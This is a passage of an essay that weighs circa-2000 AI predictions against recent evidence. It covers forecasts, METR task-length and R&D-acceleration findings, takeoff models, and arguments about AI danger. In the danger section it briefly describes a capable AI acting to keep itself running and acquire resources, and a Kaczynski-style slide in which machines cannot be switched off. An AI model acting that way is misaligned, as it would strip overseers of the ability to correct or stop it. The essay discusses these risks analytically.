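Machines do much worse when they have to speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged 38% of the best system's English responses to be human, compared with 87% for real speakers. Longer dialogues made no significant difference. The bet allows only text, so this weakness would not count against a machine.

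None of these experiments followed the bet's rules, and people still disagree about what they show. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes three views: that language models have passed the Turing test and are intelligent, that they have passed without being intelligent, and that they have not passed. A machine passed the common five-minute version four years before Kurzweil's date, but whether one will pass the harder version by then is still undecided.

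Forecasters have leaned towards Kurzweil. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) stood at 85% in September 2025. Two months earlier, traders in a play-money market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, had put his chances at 60%. Under the market's rules, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can decide the outcome. Kurzweil could therefore lose on a technicality if a capable machine exists but the official session goes wrong.

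### Scoring a probability

An estimate of 85% will look good if Kurzweil wins and poor if he loses, but it will not be simply right or wrong. Forecasters grade such estimates with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If Kurzweil wins, the 85% on Metaculus will score about 0.02 and the market's 60% will score 0.16. If he loses, they will score about 0.72 and 0.36.

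The score rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true chance is *q*, a person who states *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

"Not soon" can't be scored because it contains neither a probability nor a date. The critics of 2000 lost something by leaving these out, as an invented example shows. An optimist and a sceptic each estimate the chance that a machine will pass a five-minute Turing test by 2010, 2020 and 2030. The optimist says 30%, 60% and 95%, and the sceptic says 2%, 10% and 30%. No machine passed by 2010 or 2020, and one passed before 2030, so the sceptic was closer on the first two dates and the optimist on the third.

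| Deadline | Optimist's score | Sceptic's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.09 | 0.0004 |
| 2020 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 0.0025 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The two score almost the same. The sceptic was right to doubt the first two deadlines but badly wrong about the third. Real sceptics who doubted that anything would happen by 2010 or 2020 deserve similar credit, but nobody can say how much without numbers.

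### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true of old predictions that had already failed as well as recent ones. A gap of about twenty years is convenient for predictors because it still interests an audience, but few people will remember to check.

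Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like other people's. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error. They acknowledged the error, which did not affect the cluster.

Simon's forecasts in the 1960s looked twenty years ahead and Moravec's in 1988 looked 22, so both fit the pattern of twenty-year forecasts. The best-known forecasts of the 1990s looked further ahead, Vinge's and Kurzweil's by thirty years, Bostrom's by about 35 and Moravec's, in 1999, by 41. The pattern was a fair reason to distrust the field, but anyone who dismissed these later forecasts as twenty-year promises would have been mistaken about their dates.

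### Dates that people give now

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked when an AI system on the market would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

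The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it comes by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Without the assumption that it comes before 2100, the experts' 50% chance by 2050 falls to 40% (80% of 50%).

The panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results, and its views may have been out of date even then. It also forecast the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

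Individual forecasters disagree more widely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, records a conversation between Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

Patel, who hosts the podcast, had changed position two weeks earlier. At the start of 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away, but by November, after three months of watching AI solve mathematical problems, expected it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Forecasters often make large revisions like this, in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and a colleague, Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and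 then earlier again in 2026.

Kurzweil's prediction has barely changed. In June 2024 he told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI claims, that he still expected AI by 2029 that could perform any cognitive task an educated human can, though matching the best poets might take longer (Marcus, 2024, *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*). He was still giving a date of about 2029 in September 2026, according to the Hungarian article *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* on itmania.hu. In 1999 that date was much earlier than most experts expected, but some well-informed people now expect more than he does, and sooner.

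| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | 2027 |
| Kurzweil | Any cognitive task an educated person can do | 2029 |
| Patel | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Superforecasters | Better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2047 (median, if before 2100) |
| Experts on the same panel | The same | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |

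The milestones are defined differently, which explains part of the spread, but these dates still allow a rough comparison of the forecasts from around 2000. Kurzweil's 2029 will be closer than the Stanford experts' 2100 if human-level AI arrives before about mid-2064. The chance of that is about 60% (75% of 80%) by the expert panel's figures, and Kurzweil's date is much closer if Erdil or Patel is right. Kurzweil does less well against Moravec, whose 2040 will be closer than 2029 if human-level AI arrives after the middle of 2034. The panel gave only about a 20% chance of its arriving by 2039.

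## Did change come as a sudden break or a steady speed-up?

Besides predicting a date, the optimists expected the world to change abruptly once machines overtook people, within days or months in Vinge's case. In the discussion that Hanson organised in 1998, some of the most careful critics accepted that such machines would come but doubted that the change would be so sudden.

### Why Hanson and More doubted the jump

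Hanson started from a common picture of the intelligence explosion, in which an engineer repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter. Each improvement lets it work proportionally faster, so the next one takes slightly less time. If the first improvement takes a week, the entire infinite series takes 101 weeks, after which the engineer is infinitely intelligent.

This works only if every improvement is as hard as the first. Hanson thought people find the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years of study add less. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more slowly. Computers had made chip designers far more capable, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because chips had become harder to design. The chip example has held up well. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping Moore's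 law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

His other argument was that cleverer or faster thinking lowers the cost of some kinds of production, which gives the whole economy a one-time jump in output. If an economy that grows 3% a year gets a one-off gain of 30%, it moves about nine years ahead of its old path but still grows 3% a year afterwards.

Hanson's 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided two million years of estimated world output into hunting, farming and industry, each growing about a hundred times faster than the last. He took this as weak evidence that a new mode might appear within a century, with output doubling in days. He expected any such speed-up to happen across the whole economy, not in one machine that improved itself past everyone else. He still held that view in March 2023, a few months after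 ChatGPT appeared. His blog post *AI Risk, Again* argued that a runaway would require one system to find a way of improving itself that was far better than anyone else's and worked across a very wide range of tasks, without its owners noticing in time. He thought this combination very unlikely.

The first of two steps that More questioned in Vinge's argument was the one from human-level AI to superintelligence. He granted that engineers could easily speed up a human-level machine, but repeated Vinge's own remark that a very fast dog still can't play chess. A very fast human mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He also pointed out that human researchers already have human-level intelligence and had not yet produced anything smarter. He thought large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

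The second step was from superintelligence to a transformed world. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would work more slowly. Physical changes would take time too, unless advanced robots or nanotechnology came first. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. If millions of fast minds collaborated, he expected a surge of "impressively swift improvements" rather than the sudden break of a singularity.

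### Vinge's reply

Vinge expected a very fast transition because of an analogy with evolution, which he made in his 1993 essay and repeated in his reply to Bostrom. When More questioned the speed of change, Vinge referred him to that reply. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die. People can imagine the result of an action before they try it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought computers could bring a similar speed-up by running such simulations faster than a brain does.

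Hanson found the analogy too vague to assess. In *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, he took it to mean that progress speeds up when processors do, and gave two counterexamples. Human progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become enormously faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth. Even if the claim were true, he added, Vinge would have to explain how much extra progress a given gain in speed would bring.

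Vinge never supplied that figure. A week or so later, in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, he distinguished a "hard takeoff" from a "soft" one and ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. He ranked a very hard takeoff first, arising from networks of many small devices, and no singularity at all second, because people would never learn to manage complex software. He said a slow transition would be far safer and he hoped for one.

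### An equation for the disagreement

Hanson's missing figure can be written as an exponent. Let *I* stand for the intelligence of the machines and people who do AI research, and suppose that

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*ᵖ

The left side is the speed at which intelligence grows. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and *p* is the figure Hanson wanted. It reflects both how much faster smarter researchers find improvements and how much harder the remaining improvements are to find.

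- If *p* is below 1, the second effect is strong enough that each doubling of intelligence takes longer than the last.
- If *p* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *I* reaches infinity on a definite date. Hanson's imaginary engineer has a *p* of 2.

Nothing real becomes infinite, and Vinge said he had never meant that anything would. An infinite value in the equation means only that growth becomes extremely fast before some limit outside the equation stops it.

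Suppose *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 a year:

| Years | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The three curves differ widely after twenty years but look much alike after five, and even more alike when *k* has to be estimated from the same data. If *k* is adjusted so that all three reach the same point in year five, they never differ by more than about 3% before then, but in year 20 they stand at about 4.6, 7.4 and 75. Measurements of AI are much less accurate than 3%, so a few years of past data aren't enough to tell which curve AI is following.

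*p* is also hard to estimate because AI companies have bought more chips every year, which raises *k*, and a rising *k* can look exactly like a *p* above 1. Intelligence also has no natural unit, so the value of *p* depends on what researchers decide to measure. The same series of models can show exponential growth on one scale and a straight line on another.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, which gives models software tasks and records how long people take to do the same ones. It then estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to succeed half the time. The 3.1 hours it reported for Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026 used a stricter standard of 80%. The newsletter Understanding AI lists results for several leading models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's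 latest result, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Model | Date | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported in November 2026 | About a working week |

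The length doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Faisal gives the current figure as 3.6 months. The change came with "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's first was o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several other measures sped up at about the same time.

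Progress did speed up, but this is weak evidence for a *p* above 1. People invented the new training method, and an invention like that can raise the pace once without starting a feedback loop.

The task lengths are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The tests contained few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that forecast was much too low.

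The doubling time is more reliable than the task lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. An error that affects every model equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

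Doubling the time a task takes a human does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Most of the advance from GPT-4 to o1 therefore came in the range where longer tasks were barely harder, while later models advanced faster in the range where difficulty rose with length. If this finding holds, the speed-up since 2024 is larger than the table suggests.

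All of these tasks have answers that a computer or a person can check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November and added tests that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, is harder to use when nobody can quickly tell which results are correct. An intelligence explosion would need machines that can choose research directions, and those choices are also hard to check quickly.

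### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Steady progress in AI as a whole could still hide sudden gains in particular abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which language models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then suddenly did well. They called these abilities "emergent" because extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted them. If intelligence worked this way, a slightly larger model might be far more capable than its makers expected.

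In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued that most of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a model gets a point for a five-digit answer only if all five digits are right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores about 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%. The score seems to jump even though the model's skill has risen steadily. When the Stanford team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jumps in arithmetic mostly became smooth improvements. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in one large collection of tests appeared under just two ways of scoring, neither of which gave partial credit.

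This did not explain every case. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests, models scored no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. The pattern remained when the researchers used scores that gave partial credit.

All-or-nothing scoring is also often appropriate, since a proof with one false step is of little use. The same arithmetic applies to long tasks in which any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of finishing 693. A developer who tracks the error rate sees gradual progress, but a customer with a 300-step job sees the agent go from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

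Both sides are therefore partly right. AI does become useful suddenly, and this can surprise people who judge it by whether it can do their own work. But sudden usefulness doesn't imply a sudden change in the underlying system, which a hard takeoff requires.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If a feedback loop has begun, the first signs should appear inside the companies that build AI. The closest look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen of its staff and examined internal data on test results, computing power and hiring.

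METR concluded that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index that combines many benchmarks grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

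AI seems to have caused most of the speed-up. METR's tentative estimate is about 80%, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), though other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation. But outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

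The public data can't show whether AI progress jumped or sped up steadily. Mowshowitz admits in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's released models alone would fit a single step up with Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the blogger dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that even with those models included, it fits a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Both curves show a real acceleration but lead to different forecasts.

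Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much extra work it would take to double the pace of AI progress, and the result partly supports Hanson. A model's capability depends on computing power and on how efficiently the developer's methods use it. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. If better methods previously accounted for half of progress, they would have to advance three times as fast for total progress to double.

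Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra used a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so progress in methods rises only with the square root of labour. Advancing two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much work. After several months at that pace, the easier ideas would be used up, raising the estimate to roughly ten times as much work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the help they get from AI at about twelvefold.

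On these figures, about ten times the research effort produces twice the progress. That is a steep version of the diminishing returns Hanson described, although Cotra's model partly assumes them. The model also implies that a single increase in labour would speed up progress only temporarily, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. It has grown quickly so far because copies of a model can start work as soon as a company has chips to run them on, and each new generation is better at the work. Hanson had allowed for part of this in 1998, when he expected spurts of economic growth once humanlike workers could multiply faster than biology permits.

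Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI's help is a plausible cause. In its first filing for investors in the autumn of 2026, the company said it might meet this threshold imminently. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

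Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that the mid-July models had passed the company's early warning threshold at the time. The disagreement matters because an observed doubling would be evidence that part of the feedback loop already works, whereas an expected doubling is a forecast, like Vinge's or Kurzweil's.

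### Outside the laboratories

More's argument about institutions concerns how fast they change, which is different from how fast AI improves. Models can improve quickly while hospitals, courts and offices work much as before.

Companies and individuals have rapidly increased their spending on AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year throughout and Anthropic about tenfold. As the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total, total growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does. For example, if one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold, their combined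 revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

Productivity is harder to measure than sales. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that AI now speeds programmers up, but the method had become unreliable by then, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do the comparison tasks without AI. As in More's example of office computers, the benefit arrived later than the tools, but the delay was about a year rather than decades.

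Change is less visible in the world economy. The International Monetary Fund estimated global growth in 2025 at a little over 3%, which is no faster than usual. Hanson measured progress by world output, and by that measure neither a surge nor an explosion had begun.

Jobs may be changing sooner. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs, and AI was a possible cause, according to the study.

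AI can hardly explain the beginning of this decline, because in April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old and the longest software tasks it could do reliably took a person a few minutes. AI could explain more of the recent losses. In 1998 Vinge named lasting technological unemployment as a symptom of an approaching singularity, but he excluded jobs that merely move to other sectors. The American figures don't yet show that symptom, since other sectors added 4.4 million jobs.

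Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its effects on society, extend More's position to the present. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits METR's results on judgement.

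The argument that friction slows change is stronger for ordinary businesses than for AI companies. A hospital that wants to use AI has to satisfy regulators, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. An AI laboratory can give its agents new work the same day and needs almost no one's permission. The friction More described could therefore slow AI's effects on everyone else without slowing the feedback loop within AI companies. But laboratories still depend on the rest of the economy for chips, electricity and money, and a data centre takes years to plan and build.

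More claimed that institutions would slow the effects of superintelligence. His claim holds for the AI systems of 2026, which can do a working week's worth of programming and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but have changed the economy only gradually. His claim about superintelligence itself and Vinge's prediction of a transformation within days or months are both still open, because no machine yet outdoes people at nearly all intellectual work.

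### What would tell a surge from an explosion

In a surge, the pace of progress rises, then levels off or slows down. In an explosion, the pace keeps rising because of the machines' own work. The doubling that METR reported would look the same at the start of either, so the test is whether the pace keeps rising.

| What to watch | If it is a surge | If it is an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken for each doubling of capability | Shorter than before, then steady or longer | Shorter every time |
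| Progress if computing power stops growing | Slows down | Keeps speeding up |
| Research judgement | People still choose the directions | AI chooses them at least as well |
| World output | Grows somewhat faster over years or decades | Doubles in years or months once physical work speeds up too |

The equation makes the first test precise. Each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the one before, which is about 71% as long at *p* = 1.5 and about 141% as long at *p* = 0.5. A difference that large would show up even in noisy measurements after three or four doublings, if nothing else changed in the meantime.

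The second test is the most informative because something else usually does change. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) proposed, as a milestone for rapid progress, a two-year period before 2029 in which "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the gains from better methods) grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The milestone is clear and has a deadline, but a company could help reach it just by buying chips much faster. To detect a feedback loop, researchers would have to separate out the gains from better methods and see whether those kept accelerating on a fixed supply of chips.

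In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides that loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. The findings also count against economists who expected a shortage of computing power to cancel the benefit of extra labour, because Anthropic's progress doubled anyway. But the shortage could still appear later, as researchers try to run ten or a hundred times as many experiments on similar numbers of chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion.

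Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but he is much less sure that an explosion would follow and says it "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster. That would be a surge in More's sense, although it could bring several years of advances in a single year.

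## Which objections were about danger?

Most critics around 2000 asked whether machines would match people, and only a few of their arguments bear on whether such machines would do harm. The danger depends on what the machines can do, what goals they pursue and what they have access to. Speed alone doesn't make AI dangerous, though people have less time to prevent accidents if several years of advances arrive in one year.

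### What an argument for danger needs

An argument that AI could cause a catastrophe needs three conditions to hold at once:

- **Capability.** The machine is good enough at planning, science, programming or persuasion to do serious harm.
- **Conflicting aims.** The machine pursues something that people in general don't want, or someone uses it to pursue such a thing.
- **Access.** The machine can affect the world, whether through the internet, through equipment or through people who follow its advice.

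A machine's aims can conflict with people's without the machine being hostile. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point. Russell worried about machines that make very good decisions but pursue a goal their designers specified imperfectly. If the goal covers only some of the things people care about, the machine will often push the rest to extremes.

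Suppose a factory makes 100 + 2*y* tonnes of goods a day, where *y* is the waste it dumps in a river, anywhere from 0 to 50 tonnes. A system that maximises output will set *y* to 50. If its designers subtract three tonnes of output for each tonne of waste, it will maximise 100 − *y* instead and set *y* to 0. Neither choice involves malice. Russell added that any sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both would help it finish its task.

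The argument doesn't need a conscious machine, a copied brain or an overnight jump. A machine that took ten years to become dangerous would still be dangerous. Most of the old objections therefore leave the three conditions untouched:

| Objection | Condition it would remove if true | Bearing on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Software: people can't write a program as complex as a mind | Capability | Direct, but training produced capable machines without such a program |
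| The brain: engineers can't copy it | None | None, because developers took another route |
| Bodies: intelligence needs one | Capability | Partial: machines reason without bodies, but clumsy robots limit physical access |
| Consciousness: a machine can behave intelligently without a mind | None, unless harmful aims have to be felt | None on Russell's account, though Searle disagreed |
| Dates: hardware trends can't tell anyone when AI will arrive | None | Indirect: a later arrival leaves more time to prepare |
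| Suddenness: change will be gradual | None | Indirect: people have time to notice mistakes and correct them |

Brooks used the uncertainty about dates as a reason not to worry. In a 2014 blog post that MIRI quotes, he cited Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 predictions and concluded that everyone was guessing. He told readers to relax, because with spectacular luck the next thirty years would produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard". Sotala found this odd, because if nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, nobody should be confident that it is far away. MIRI added that a distant date is little comfort if making AI safe takes even longer, for example if human-level AI is 200 years away and a safe version is 250. Nobody has defined a lizard's intentionality well enough to score Brooks's forecast, but by 2026 AI could do a working week's worth of programming.

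### Joy's warning and the reply to it

Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote the best-known warning of the period, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He traced his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil and Searle in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always regarded sentient robots as science fiction, and was shocked that someone he respected expected them soon.

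Kurzweil gave Joy part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to read. The passage that troubled him most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually society would be too complex for people to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately or machines to seize it. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning.

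Joy's main fear was of technologies that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a microscopic robot could multiply. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but the new technologies might let a small group cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Joy wanted researchers to give up some kinds of knowledge. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001), the leading optimist, rejected that remedy but said he shared Joy's concern about self-replication. He thought the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos was short-sighted to doubt that faster chips would lead to smarter machines.

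John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, published the most substantial reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused Joy of tunnel vision, saying he saw technology's momentum but overlooked the social forces that could slow it. Futurists in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and international treaties greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. A longer version of the reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), adds that in 1974 experts still expected about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country had only about 100 by then.

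They also argued that nothing copies itself in isolation. A germ needs hosts and a machine needs materials and power, so people can limit copying by changing the surroundings. They cited Thomas Malthus as someone who had overlooked such influences. By their account, his arithmetic implied that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger and food production only nine times larger, but the population had grown about sixfold and food had kept pace. Exaggerating the threat had also done harm, because Malthus's reasoning helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

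Brown and Duguid thought worries about robots were premature, because robots could not learn "in any significant way" and computers were about as far as ever from having the common sense and language of a five-year-old. In the longer version, they cited experts at a 2000 robotics conference who rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five.

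The claim about learning has failed, since today's AI acquires its abilities by learning. Brown and Duguid also wrote that artificial life would not threaten society until it could do things like enter a debate, take a class or survive a committee meeting. AI has since proved more persuasive than debate champions.

Their point about surroundings has held up better. Kimi K2's trillion parameters take up about a terabyte, so running a copy at a useful speed requires a set of expensive chips and the electricity to power them. A model that large can't spread from laptop to laptop as a computer virus does. But smaller models need less equipment, and developers keep making them more capable.

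The evidence on social brakes is mixed. California's decision to bar Waymo's cars from its freeways is the kind of brake Brown and Duguid described. But an AI model seems harder to stop than a nuclear plant, which has neighbours, takes years to build and needs a licence before it runs. A developer can release a model to millions of people in a day. It is still unclear whether society can slow AI in time to prevent a catastrophe.

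### Bad software as insurance

Lanier had a different reason for not sharing Joy's fear. He called the faults of software "the best insurance our species has for long term survival" and joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from its robot conquerors. More seriously, he expected genetic engineering to depend on software, so as long as software was bad, designing and checking each change to a living thing would be slow and expensive. That would make near-immortality a luxury, but it would also make the engineered plagues that Joy feared hard to produce.

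Lanier also thought people would remain in control. He imagined three likely versions of a world full of microscopic robots. The robots might run old software such as Linux, evolve as slowly as living things, or do new things quickly but depend on humans. He believed that particular people would be responsible for whatever happened, and that "machine autonomy" was just another name for abdicating that responsibility.

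Lanier's insurance argument is about capability, and like the rest of his argument that software is brittle, it is half right. Software flaws may even add to the danger, because attackers can exploit them. OpenAI's agents confirmed 948 flaws in Linux. If an attacker had only an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999⁹⁴⁸, or about 61%. Defenders can use the same agents to repair the flaws, as OpenAI did, so the outcome depends partly on who finds them first.

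AI developers also don't count on bad software to prevent biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the company's safety policy, including a revised threshold for models that could help people develop new biological and chemical weapons. Nobody has used AI to cause an epidemic, so this part of Lanier's argument is still open.

His claim about control is still open too. People can still switch off the AI systems of 2026, but Lanier and Kaczynski were describing much the same process, in which people let machines decide things for them. Lanier blamed the people, while Kaczynski thought they would end up with no practical choice, but control would be just as hard to recover either way.

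### Ambition and cooperation

In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Nielsen questioned whether superintelligent machines would want power. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that very intelligent beings may neither want to control everyone else's lives nor be able to. People and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth because they mostly occupy different niches. Machines might likewise find a niche that people don't use.

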